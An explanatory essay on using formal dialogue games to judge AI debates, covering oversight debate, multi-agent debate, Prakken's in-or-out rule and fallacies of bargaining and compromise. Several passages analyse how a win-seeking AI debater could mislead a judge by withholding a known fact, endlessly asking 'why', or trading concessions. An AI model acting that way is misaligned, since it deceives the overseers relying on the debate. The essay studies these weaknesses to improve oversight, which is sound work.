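# Formal dialogue games as a standard for judging the quality of AI debates

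## What is a dialogue game, and why judge AI debates by one?

A dialogue game is a set of rules that fix what each speaker in a conversation may say at a given point, what the speaker must then defend, and how the conversation ends. Philosophers began to build the modern versions around 1970 to explain fallacies, and computer scientists later adopted them as protocols for software that argues with other software. Language models now argue too, with each other and before judges, and researchers mostly score these debates by whether the right answer comes out. A dialogue game adds a standard for the exchange itself. Using its rules, a reader of the transcript can check whether a debater answered the challenges it met, whether it withdrew claims openly or just stopped mentioning them, and whether a reason settled the disagreement.

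### Two practices called debate

"Debate" names two practices in AI research, and they have less in common than the shared word suggests.

Oversight debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers, but this stops working once the raters cannot tell a good answer from a subtly bad one. In debate, a second system of comparable ability looks for the flaws, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes.

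In the original design, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to prefer the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge considers only the line of argument the two opponents have picked out, not everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical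 claim that may hold in some settings but not others. Their design has hardly any rules about the statements themselves, but their discussion of the example includes one, that an agent that switches arguments loses. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

Multi-agent debate has no judge in its basic form. An early source is *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which several instances of a model answer the same question, see one another's answers and revise their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which each agent first answers alone, then answers again in each later round after seeing the others' responses from the previous one. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. The agents have no sides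 to defend, and the aim is a more accurate answer, whereas oversight debate aims to enable a judge to supervise. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also distinguish debate before a judge from round-robin discussion with a vote.

The second practice may not deserve the name. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard version shows every agent every answer but never requires an agent to address a particular claim made by another. They consider it closer to answer sharing than to deliberation.

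### What an outcome score leaves out

Researchers usually score both practices by outcome. For oversight debate, they measure how often the judge reaches the correct verdict, often in comparison with "consultancy", where the judge hears a single advocate. For multi-agent debate, they measure the accuracy of the final answers or of the vote. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that outcome scores are simple, objective and comparable across models. It also gives the main objection to them, which is that a model can reach a correct answer from memory, or through steps whose errors happen to cancel, and the score cannot distinguish these cases from sound reasoning.

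How often this happens seems to depend on the task. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that on 146 olympiad-style mathematics problems, models gave the correct answer 80.1% of the time, but human graders accepted the reasoning in only 39.7% of cases, so about half of the correct answers had sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found almost no correct answers with unsound reasoning on MATH-500, a more routine set of mathematics problems. It attributes this to the size of the solution space, since invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right answer when so many wrong ones are possible. But when models had to pick the better of two responses, it found that they often picked correctly and gave a flawed critique. Guessing between two responses is right half the time, and a debate judge's task is much closer to this one than to solving a mathematics problem.

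A judge may also have known the answer beforehand, so its accuracy after the debate can overstate how much the debate helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore compares the judge's accuracy before and after the debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

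A debate can get a good outcome score even when the debaters' replies to each other contribute nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose and defend a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. When they removed the rebuttals, the judge did about as well, and almost all of the benefit came from the second model's opening stance. The problems were ones a program can check, and the debates had only two rounds of speeches, so rebuttals may matter more elsewhere.

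For multi-agent debate, *Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches a similar result mathematically. It models each agent as having a degree of belief in the correct answer, which the agent updates after seeing the other agents' answers. Under the model's assumptions, this belief is a martingale, meaning its expected value in the next round equals its current value. Individual agents' beliefs change, but on average they move no closer to the correct answer, and the improvement over a single agent comes mainly from the majority vote. The trajectories measured in experiments were also essentially flat.

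The form of the exchange can still make a difference. Bao and colleagues added a step in which each agent advises every other agent on its reasoning before any of them revises. With four agents and five rounds, the average accuracy of individual agents on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 29.8% to 35.4%. A control with the same general instruction to debate, but no directed advice, reached only 30.4%. Requiring agents to address a particular peer's argument therefore seems to improve accuracy more than general encouragement to debate. Accuracy figures do not show why, so Bao and colleagues also examined the individual utterances and changes of answer.

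Examining utterances in this way is process scoring, and several forms of it already exist. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, breaks each turn into separate arguments and measures how closely each one resembles its nearest predecessor in the same debate. A high value indicates that the debaters are repeating themselves, although, as Lai notes, the measure cannot distinguish a rebuttal from a repetition. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a rubric from school debating. A language model rates each side from 1 to 5 on written clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct, and a debate passes if both sides reach 27 points out of 30. Clarity and organization make up a third of that total, and both reward good presentation. The rating is also an overall impression, so two people who disagree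 about it have little to check, whereas judging by a dialogue game relies on smaller and more definite facts.

### The parts of a dialogue game

Prakken's review of the field, *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006), uses an argument about a car as an example. Paul claims that the car is safe. Olga asks why, and Paul answers that it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but claims that the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause. Paul concedes that the reports exist but replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then gives a new reason, the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his original claim.

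Every utterance in a dialogue game is a move, and most systems use only a few types of move. Each type has a fixed effect on the speaker's commitment store, the public record of statements the speaker must currently defend or accept.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | asserts *p* | adds *p* |
| why *p* | asks for grounds for *p* | none |
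| *p* since *q* | offers *q* as a reason for *p* | adds *q*, and in some systems *p* as well |
| concede *p* | accepts *p* from the other side | adds *p* |
| retract *p* | withdraws *p* | removes *p* |

Another common move is the question, in which a speaker asks for the other side's opinion on a statement. Reply rules determine which moves can answer which. After "why *p*", for instance, the other speaker may typically give a reason for *p* or retract it, but may not change the subject. This is the simplest form of the burden of proof, in which a speaker who makes a claim must support it when challenged or retract it. Turn-taking rules determine who moves next, and termination rules determine when the dialogue ends. In Prakken's formal account, it ends when no legal move remains. Outcome rules determine the result, which is a winner and a loser in a persuasion dialogue, and a division of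 whatever the parties were bargaining over in a negotiation.

The stores make the car dispute easy to audit. By the end, Olga's store contains the claim that the car has an airbag, so a reader can see that she conceded that point without conceding the dispute. "The car is safe" was removed from Paul's store immediately after an argument he did not answer, so a reader can find both the retraction and the reason that preceded it.

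Commitments are different from beliefs. A defendant who pleads innocent is committed, in this sense, to being innocent, even if they know they are guilty. This makes commitments convenient for judging language models, because a judge can read what a model has written but can't easily establish what it believes.

McBurney and Parsons (2009) explain in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* that dialogue games differ from the games of economic theory because they ignore payoffs, and that some have no winner. An economist starts from what each player stands to gain and works out which strategies are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. A dialogue game sets rules for which utterances are allowed and leaves strategy to the players. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since Prakken describes two-party persuasion as zero-sum. The 2018 oversight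 proposal is a game in the economist's sense, with rewards and equilibria but almost none of the rules a dialogue game has about what counts as a proper reply.

### From medieval disputations to software agents

Logicians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries wrote treatises on a form of disputation called *obligatio*. Uckelman (2012) reconstructs its rules in *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems*. An Opponent puts forward a statement, often a false one, and a Respondent agrees to uphold it. The Respondent must then grant whatever follows from that statement and the earlier answers, deny whatever conflicts with them, and answer irrelevant questions according to the facts. The Opponent ends the session by calling "Cedat tempus" ("time's up"), and the participants check whether the Respondent kept to the obligations. Because the test was consistency, a Respondent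 could uphold a falsehood throughout and still answer well.

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin took inspiration from these disputations in the book *Fallacies* (1970) and a 1971 paper. Logic textbooks of the time had trouble explaining fallacies such as begging the question, because an argument that assumes its own conclusion is formally valid. According to course notes from McMaster University, Hamblin treated fallacies as violations of the rules of a dialogue. *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) quotes Hamblin's definition of a system of such rules as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Hamblin also introduced the commitment store, which keeps track of what the speakers have said, and proposed criteria for a good argument that require the other party to accept the premises, whether or not they are true. If such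 games are used to judge AI debates, two debaters who share a false premise can therefore argue from it without breaking any rules.

Jim Mackenzie, a student of Hamblin's, continued the work on circular argument and introduced a game called DC in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979). Wells and Reed (2012), in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, explain that DC added rules under which the legality of a move can depend on logical relations within a store. For example, a speaker may demand that the other side resolve a contradiction only if the other side's store contains one. In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe widened the subject by sorting dialogues into six types, including persuasion and negotiation. They argued that some fallacies arise when speakers slip improperly from one type into another.

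By then computer scientists had found their own uses for dialogue games. Researchers on AI and law wanted to model fair procedure as well as valid inference. According to McBurney and Parsons, designers of software agents needed to limit the possible utterances at each turn, because general-purpose languages for communication between agents allowed too many. These agents typically exchanged statements in a formal language, so a program could apply the game's rules directly. Language models write ordinary prose, so a person or another model first has to decide which move each sentence counts as.

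### Judging a transcript as a persuasion dialogue

The proposal is to label the moves in the transcript of an AI debate, keep the commitment stores up to date, note who had to prove what, and check whether the result fits a persuasion dialogue, which starts from a difference of opinion and aims to resolve it by reasons. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does much of this and found that the formal ranking of debaters differed widely from the ranking by readers. If the method works, it should distinguish a productive debate from three things that can look like one.

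Two models reviewing a piece of software might disagree about how serious a flaw is and settle on a rating halfway between their own, though no evidence in the transcript supports the midpoint. They are then bargaining to reach a deal instead of trying to find out which rating is right. Concession trading is harder to spot. One model accepts that the flaw is serious, and in return the other accepts that a second flaw is harmless. Each concession is a legal move when read alone, but neither model gives a reason for it. A zero-sum reward ought to discourage such trades, since one debater's gain is the other's loss, but standard multi-agent debate has no such reward.

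A debate collapses when disagreement ends without an argument that accounts for it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed a panel of seven models from seven providers as they judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct. After one round in which each model saw the others' verdicts and at most 400 characters of reasoning from each, disagreement had nearly vanished. Final accuracy is a poor test for collapse, because a panel can collapse onto the right answer as easily as onto a wrong one. Agreement is also a poor test, because a successful persuasion dialogue ends with the parties sharing a view too. Any evidence of collapse therefore has to come from the moves that led to the agreement.

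Some debate formats already include a rule like this. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes agents that produce no reasoning steps after a debate, and a format that prevents this by requiring agents to name a ground for every claim. An agent in that format must name a ground when it adopts a peer's answer, though it can still name one that had nothing to do with the change.

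## How does a formal persuasion dialogue decide who is ahead?

The usual rule in philosophy is that a persuasion dialogue ends when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. Debaters who want to avoid losing have no reason to do either, and they can nearly always add another argument or ask for grounds for another premise until the other side tires and agrees to stop. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, therefore defined a current winner for every stage of a dialogue. To find that winner, a reader needs to know what each move was and which earlier move it answered. Robinson and colleagues adapted this framework for PERSUASIO, their platform for scoring debates with language models.

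### Attacks and surrenders

In a dialogue in this framework, one player, the proponent, defends a single topic and the other, the opponent, challenges it. After the opening move, each move must reply to one earlier move by the other player, though not necessarily the latest one. A reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
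|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* |
| why *p* | *p* since *q* | retract *p* |
| *p* since *q* | why *q*, or a counterargument that defeats the argument | concede *q*, or concede *p* if the argument is itself a counterargument |
| concede *p* | none | none |
| retract *p* | none | none |

Concessions and retractions have no replies because they end a line of dispute.

A counterargument can argue for the opposite conclusion, argue that a premise is false, or accept the premises and argue that they do not support the conclusion in this case. Paul's reply about unreliable newspapers did the last of these. A counterargument must also defeat its target, and whether it does can depend on which argument is stronger. Prakken's rules take the answer from a separate logic, which the game's designer has to supply. When the debaters write ordinary English, a person or a model has to make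 the judgement instead.

Moves affect commitments as in the car example, and in this version a speaker who gives an argument becomes committed to both its premises and its conclusion. Asking "why" creates no commitment, so a player who only asks "why" has nothing to defend. Players may never reply to their own moves, give the same reply to the same target twice, or attack a point they have already conceded.

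### The in-or-out rule

Every claim, challenge and argument has a status, which is either "in" or "out":

- A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is out.
- Otherwise the move is out.

The proponent is ahead when the opening move is in, and the opponent is ahead when it is out.

A move without replies is in, because nothing attacks it. A reader can therefore start from the unanswered moves and work back to the opening one. Prakken proved that this gives every move in a finite dialogue exactly one status. In an endless chain of attacks, the statuses would not be unique, since one could count either all the odd-numbered moves or all the even-numbered ones as in. Conceding one premise does not count as surrendering to the whole argument, because the other premises may still be in dispute.

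Suppose that two AI debaters disagree about whether a software patch is safe to release. P marks the proponent's moves and O the opponent's.

| Move | Content | Replies to | Added to the speaker's commitments | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Claim: the patch is safe to release. | – | The patch is safe. | Proponent |
| O2 | Why is it safe? | P1 | Nothing | Opponent |
| P3 | It is safe since all tests pass and the tests cover the changed code. | O2 | All tests pass. The tests cover the changed code. | Proponent |
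| O4 | Concede: all tests pass. | P3 | All tests pass. | Proponent |
| O5 | The tests do not cover the changed code, since the patch changes the login path and the login path is untested. | P3 | The tests do not cover the changed code. The patch changes the login path. The login path is untested. | Opponent |
| P6 | Why think the login path is untested? | O5 | Nothing | Proponent |
| O7 | It is untested since the coverage report lists no test that runs it. | P6 | The coverage report lists no test that runs the login path. | Opponent |

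We can check the last row by working back from O7, which is in because it has no reply. O7 attacks P6, so P6 is out. P6 was the only attack on O5, so O5 is in. O5 attacks P3, so P3 is out. P3 was the only answer to O2, so O2 is in and P1 is out.

The proponent's commitment store does not show any of this. It still contains "the patch is safe" and both premises of P3, because the proponent has retracted nothing.

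The proponent could now ask for grounds for the statement about the coverage report, or retract its claim in reply to O2. It could also go back to O2 and give a different reason, for instance that the patch is safe because the release ships with the new login code switched off. This argument would make O2 out and P1 in again. The proponent would then be ahead without having answered the objection about the login path, because its claim would no longer depend on the tests.

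Nobody has checked yet whether the code is switched off. A new assertion counts as "in" until someone attacks it, so a side can be ahead only because it spoke last.

### Moves that bear on the result

The reply table alone does not keep a dialogue on its subject. Earlier games were looser still. In Mackenzie's, Prakken points out, one player may claim *p*, the other may claim *q*, and the first may then ask about *r*, even though the three statements are unrelated. A reply structure rules that out, but it still lets a player attack an argument the other side has stopped relying on.

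Prakken's stricter version adds a test of relevance. An attack is relevant only if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant only if an attack at the same point would have been relevant. The concession in O4 passes this test because the opponent could instead have asked for grounds for "all tests pass", which would have put the opponent ahead.

In this version, the turn passes as soon as the speaker is ahead. Each turn therefore consists of any number of relevant surrenders followed by at most one attack, as in O4 and O5. Suppose that after O5 the opponent wanted to add that the patch is unsafe because it doubles memory use. The table permits this as a counterargument to P3, but the opponent is already ahead, so the objection would not change who is ahead and the opponent has to save it for later. If the proponent switches to the argument about disabled login code,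 any further attack on P3 becomes irrelevant. The opponent must then attack the new argument or find another objection that affects the opening claim.

Holding back a second objection makes more sense in conversation, where the other side can answer the first one immediately, than in debates where speakers take turns giving whole speeches. Parliamentary debate, which Prakken mentions, has this format, as do most AI debates. A weaker test for such cases uses what Prakken calls a winning part, a set of moves that is enough to keep a player ahead. An attack is weakly relevant if it creates a new winning part for the speaker or removes one of the other player's. Under this test, the opponent may raise both the untested login path and the memory use in one speech, and the proponent has to answer both to get ahead again.

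Both tests look only at the structure of the dialogue, so an argument that gives an irrelevant reason for a disputed claim can pass. Prakken's example is "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round". The test can catch a debater that keeps attacking an abandoned argument, but the other debater has to object to an irrelevant reason.

Requiring every move to name its target rules out cross-examination in which the questioner conceals where the questions lead. Prakken treats this as the main limitation of the approach. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with them on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. The prosecutor waits for a yes to both before asking whether all students are away at that time. The first two questions don't attack anything at the time they are asked, so the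 reply table doesn't allow them. A debater probing another model for inconsistencies might well want to ask questions in this way.

### When the winner has the better arguments

The in-or-out rule would be a poor standard if the player who was ahead often had the weaker case. Prakken therefore compared who is winning under the rule with what follows logically from the arguments the players have exchanged.

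If a player retracts a challenged premise or leaves the challenge unanswered, arguments that rely on that premise do not count. The premises of the remaining arguments, called defended arguments, form a shared pool of information, which can also be used to build arguments that neither player thought of. The comparison then depends on whether this pool justifies the topic.

A second, imagined contest determines whether an argument for the topic is "justified". One side puts forward the argument, the other side answers with any counterargument it can build from the pool, and they continue in turn. The argument is justified if the first side can always answer until the other side has nothing left to put forward. This standard, called grounded semantics, is cautious because when two arguments defeat each other and nothing else decides between them, neither is justified.

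Prakken proved that the proponent is ahead exactly when the players have produced an argument for the topic that the pool justifies. The theorem has three conditions:

- The dialogue is finite.
- Neither player has surrendered on any point.
- The dialogue is logically completed, meaning that the players have made every counterargument that the premises put forward in the dialogue make possible, apart from ones padded with unnecessary steps.

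The theorem has the condition about surrenders because a player can lose a good position by conceding or retracting something it could have defended. The condition also excludes the patch dialogue, because O4 is a concession. Without O4, the opponent would still be ahead.

Logical completion is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the proponent had argued that the patch is safe because it passed its tests on the new version of the database. The opponent objects that the patch doubles memory use, and the proponent replies that memory is no problem because the live servers still run the old version, which needs little. The proponent is now ahead. But its two arguments together show that the tests ran on one version and the live servers use another, which is a serious weakness. If the opponent doesn't notice, the proponent stays ahead even though the premises stated so far no longer justify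 its claim.

The same example shows why Prakken lets players return to earlier moves. If the game allowed only one reply to each move, the opponent would have used its reply to the first argument to make the memory objection, and could not go back to raise the mismatch between versions once the second argument exposed it. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater who switches arguments should lose, which carries a similar risk. This rule stops a debater from escaping every objection by changing its case, but it can also exclude the argument that ought to settle the matter.

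Since few real dialogues are logically completed, Prakken also asked what would happen if the players continued an unfinished one using only arguments from the defended pool. Suppose again that nobody has surrendered. If the proponent has a strategy that is certain to win this continuation, the pool justifies the topic. The converse holds if no argument has infinitely many counterarguments and the pool does not change during the continuation. The pool can change because a player may answer an old challenge and so return a discarded counterargument to it. All these results also hold under both relevance tests.

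If players must keep their commitments consistent at all times, the theorem about completed dialogues still holds, but the results about continuing an unfinished one fail. In Prakken's counterexample, the proponent supports a premise with one reason, is challenged on that reason, and switches to another. Later, the proponent's only good reply to a new objection relies on the first reason being false. The proponent may not make that reply while still committed to the first reason, and may not retract the first reason because the retraction would be irrelevant. A player with a justified claim can therefore be behind and have no permitted move that would put them ahead. An evaluation that penalised every contradiction between an abandoned argument and a current one would also risk judging a debater with a justified claim to be behind.

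These theorems by Prakken relate the winner to the premises that the players let stand, and none of them requires those premises to be true. If the proponent says that the login code is switched off and the opponent never asks for grounds, the statement joins the pool and can justify the claim.

### Results that reach the speakers' beliefs

Other researchers have obtained a stronger result by connecting the outcome of a dialogue to what the participants believe, but they had to assume much more about how the participants behave. Their results concern soundness and completeness. A dialogue system is sound relative to a benchmark if it never produces a result that the benchmark rules out, and complete if it produces every result that the benchmark supports.

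In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter (2009) studied inquiry, dialogue in which the participants try to find something out together. Two software agents each have a finite, possibly inconsistent set of beliefs, and each belief has a preference rank. The benchmark is the conclusion that a single agent would reach if it had both agents' beliefs.

One of Black and Hunter's examples concerns a mammogram, though the medical content is only illustrative. A patient's software agent has a record that she is pregnant and has breast pain that does not follow her menstrual cycle. A surgeon's agent has a rule that such pain calls for a mammogram, and a higher-ranked rule against mammograms during pregnancy. Neither agent can settle the question alone. Over 17 moves they jointly build an argument for the mammogram and a stronger one against it, so the argument for it fails. Pooling all the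 agents' beliefs at the start would give the same answer, but Black and Hunter note that privacy restrictions can prevent this in medicine, and that large sets of beliefs may be impractical to send.

Black and Hunter proved that these dialogues always end and are sound and complete. The proofs depend on a strategy they call exhaustive, in which an agent never makes anything up and must put forward every argument the rules allow that it can build from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. If it has none, it must open a sub-dialogue on any rule that might help, and it may propose to close only when it has nothing left to contribute. When the agents test whether an argument survives objections, completeness covers only the first argument given for the topic, so the dialogue can end without a result even though a different argument would have survived.

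Black and Hunter call the benchmark ideal only on the assumption that both agents are equally expert. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the best result might be the one the consultant would reach by ignoring the student's beliefs. And if both agents share a false belief, a sound and complete dialogue will reproduce the error.

*Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2012) obtains a similar result using assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument uses rules to derive its conclusion from assumptions. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. The two agents exchange rules, assumptions and contraries one at a time, and the dialogue is complete when both pass, one after the other.

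Their example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Two jurors assume that a boy accused of murder has not been proven guilty. Testimony from either of two witnesses, if believable, would overturn that assumption. Juror 8 knows that the second witness contradicts the first, and that poor eyesight would discredit the second. Juror 9 knows that the second witness has poor eyesight. The jurors can answer both testimonies only by combining what they know.

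Fan and Toni's theorem requires agents that are truthful and thorough. A truthful agent says only what it knows, and a thorough agent never passes while the rules still allow it to say something truthful. When both agents behave this way, a claim is acceptable given what they said if and only if it is acceptable given everything they jointly know. This holds under three standards of acceptability, including the grounded one.

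They also considered focused dialogues, which examine only one way of proving or defending the claim. If such a dialogue succeeds, the claim is acceptable given the agents' joint knowledge under two of the three standards. If it fails, the claim may still be acceptable, because another line of defence might have worked. Debates in the style of Irving and colleagues also narrow a large question down to one disputed line, so it seems that losing on that line does not show that the answer was wrong. Even the positive result depends on the debaters withholding nothing.

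In their later paper, *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) did not require honesty and allowed agents to utter rules they had invented. They still proved soundness, meaning that if a dialogue succeeds by their criteria, its claim is acceptable given what the agents said. But the guarantee is weaker without honesty, because the claim is tested only against the content of the dialogue, much as in Prakken's theorems, and an invented rule counts for as much as a real one until someone successfully attacks it.

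### Why an oversight debate fits badly

Like a persuasion dialogue, an oversight debate has two sides and one winner, so persuasion seems the natural model for it. But the two differ in who chose the sides, what the debaters gain by arguing, and whom they have to convince.

Designers of oversight debates often assign each debater the answer it must defend. The in-or-out rule can still be applied, because Prakken also fixes the roles of proponent and opponent in advance and does not assume that players believe their commitments. In an ordinary persuasion dialogue, a player who concedes the topic has, at least officially, accepted the other view, which resolves the conflict. But a model defending an assigned answer may never have held the view it gives up, so its concession is weaker evidence that the opposing argument was good.

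The reward for winning matters more, because it undermines the assumptions behind the strongest theorems. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, consider it reasonable to expect speakers to be honest and exhaustive in inquiry, where participants share the aim of finding the truth. They describe persuasion dialogues as adversarial and zero-sum, and point out that participants cannot attack their own arguments in persuasion but should be able to in inquiry. They recommend that researchers turn from persuasion to inquiry for joint reasoning between people and AI systems.

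In the patch case, suppose the proponent knows that someone disabled a failing test the day before. Under Black and Hunter's strategy, the proponent would have to disclose this as soon as the rules made it a legal objection. A debater rewarded for winning would keep quiet. Oversight debate relies on the opponent to reveal such facts, which works if the opponent can find the disabled test. If only the proponent can access that information, the debate can follow every rule in Prakken's framework and still end with the proponent ahead.

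A player that wants only to win can also exploit the rules. Prakken warned that software programmed to be self-interested will search every possibility to avoid losing, so designers may have to write down conventions that people would follow unprompted. The easiest tactic is to keep asking why. Each "why" aimed at a new premise puts the asker ahead, adds nothing to the asker's commitments, and forces the other player to produce another premise, which is open to the same question.

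When the number of turns is fixed, the last speaker usually wins under the strict relevance rule. A player with a relevant attack available always ends its turn ahead, and a bare "why" is nearly always available. If the patch dialogue ran for one more turn, the proponent could take the lead by asking what shows that the coverage report lists no login test, even if the judge had the report open. Prakken mentions two possible remedies. The game can include a body of knowledge that neither side may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the player who asked "why" has to argue against the premise.

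In his review, Prakken distinguishes pure persuasion, where the players' own commitments determine the result, from conflict resolution, where a third party may decide. His example of conflict resolution is a criminal trial, in which a court can convict a suspect who maintains their innocence to the end. An oversight debate is also conflict resolution, since the judge can rule against a debater that has conceded nothing. But the 2005 framework has only two players, and Prakken left adding a neutral third party to further work. His later model of adjudication dialogues gives the judge a formal role.

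Without such a role, the judge may rule against the current winner, whichever side that is. At O7 the opponent is ahead, but the judge may know of login tests that the coverage report omits, and rule for the proponent. If the proponent then says that the release ships with the login code switched off, and the debate ends there, the proponent is ahead by the rule. The judge may still rule for the opponent, who had no turn left to question that statement.

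## How can a transcript show that a debate has turned into bargaining?

The in-or-out rule treats a concession the same way whatever caused it. Suppose the opponent in the patch dialogue accepts that the tests cover the changed code. The opponent may have changed its position because of an argument or because the proponent offered something in return, but the move is a surrender either way. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what kind of dialogue the debaters were having at that point.

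### Six types of dialogue

Walton and Krabbe's classification of 1995 sorts dialogues by the situation they start from and by what the participants want, separately and together. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, give it in roughly this form:

| Type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other party | Resolve the conflict by verbal means |
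| Negotiation | Conflict of interests and a need to cooperate | Get the best deal for oneself | Make a deal |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Find a proof or destroy one | Increase knowledge and reach agreement |
| Deliberation | Need for action | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge |
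| Eristic (a quarrel) | Conflict and antagonism | Strike at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | Reach a provisional accommodation |

Real conversations often mix these types. Walton and Macagno describe debate in front of a third party, the form an oversight debate takes, as a mixture of persuasion and quarrel.

Persuasion and negotiation are easy to confuse because both start from a conflict. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2020) presents a grid by Walton and Krabbe in which the two differ only in their goal. Persuasion aims at a stable resolution and negotiation at a practical settlement. The opening of a transcript therefore may not show which is happening.

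Persuasion and negotiation use the same words differently, which adds to the confusion. In a persuasion dialogue, a speaker who makes a concession accepts a claim. In a negotiation, as Walton and Macagno explain, a speaker's commitments are goods or services that the speaker gives up in the hope of getting something comparable back, not assertions that something is true.

Participants can also change from one type of dialogue to another partway through. This is called a dialogue shift, and it is often useful. Aberdein describes how a mathematical proof can begin in an inquiry among colleagues, go through a persuasion dialogue when sceptics check it, and end in information-seeking dialogues when teachers present it to students.

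In an embedded shift, the new dialogue helps the original one progress. Walton and Macagno discuss a homeowner whose building contract requires concrete foundations but doesn't say how deep. The contractor suggests two feet, and the owner thinks five is more usual. The contractor then argues that the owner should give way on this because the contractor gave way on steel girders for the roof. The owner refuses to trade and asks about government standards, the depth of other foundations in the area and the risk of earthquakes. These questions begin an information-seeking dialogue embedded in the negotiation, and the two can return to the contract once they have the answers.

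In an open shift, the parties close one dialogue and agree to start another. In a hidden shift, one party changes the type of dialogue and the other hasn't agreed or hasn't noticed. In Walton and Macagno's example, a union leader arguing for a pay raise mentions that the workers may go on strike. The president of the board replies that the other board members would rather close the shop. They are now exchanging threats instead of discussing whether the workers should get the raise.

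Software designers can make shifts between dialogue types explicit by writing rules for them. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, describes a "control layer" that handles the choice of dialogue type and the transitions between types. Most AI debates have no such layer, so a reader has to infer any shift from what the debaters wrote.

### Offers in place of arguments

In Walton and Krabbe's terms, a speaker in a persuasion dialogue commits the fallacy of bargaining by making offers instead of arguments. Bargaining can be a sensible way to end a dispute, but it is a fallacy when the speaker starts it without properly closing the persuasion dialogue and without the other party's agreement.

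In 2020, the philosophers Godden and Casey published an example that Walton had suggested to them. A buyer tells a car salesperson that they don't want a certain car because they doubt it has adequate safety features, such as anti-lock brakes. The salesperson offers a $1,000 discount, which has no bearing on whether the car is safe. The salesperson could have replied that the specification contains a misprint and the car does have anti-lock brakes, or that it has autonomous braking, which is safer still. An offer to install the brakes would also have been a proper answer, because it would change the fact the buyer was worried about. An offer can therefore respond to a reason, and a reader has to check whether it does.

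Van Laar and Krabbe (2019), in *Pressure and Argumentation in Public Controversies*, describe a related fallacy that they call *argumentum ad carotam*, after the carrot dangled in front of a donkey. A speaker commits it by making clear that the other party will be rewarded for retracting or withholding a claim, an argument or a criticism. In one of their examples, from a dispute over Dutch nature policy, a conservationist said that officials had promised to support his association in Brussels if he dropped his legal action and retracted a critical letter. The minister denied that the officials had pressured him.

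AI debaters usually have no money or political support to offer, but they can offer concessions. If one debater offers to accept a claim provided that the other drops an objection, the offer fits van Laar and Krabbe's definition, with the concession as the reward.

The fallacy of middle ground is mistaking a compromise for a resolution. *Reply to David Godden's Commentary on "Splitting a Difference of Opinion"* (Van Laar and Krabbe, 2016) gives the example of two prisoners who each believe that they are morally entitled to a reward of 5 and that the other is entitled to nothing. They negotiate and agree on 3 each. Either prisoner can accept the 3 as a reasonable deal without making a mistake, but one who comes to think that they were only ever entitled to 3 has committed the fallacy, since nobody gave an argument for that.

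If two models rate the severity of a software flaw at 9 and 5 and settle on 7, they commit a fallacy if they report the 7 as a finding. They would avoid it by reporting both original ratings and saying that they used 7 to get on with the work.

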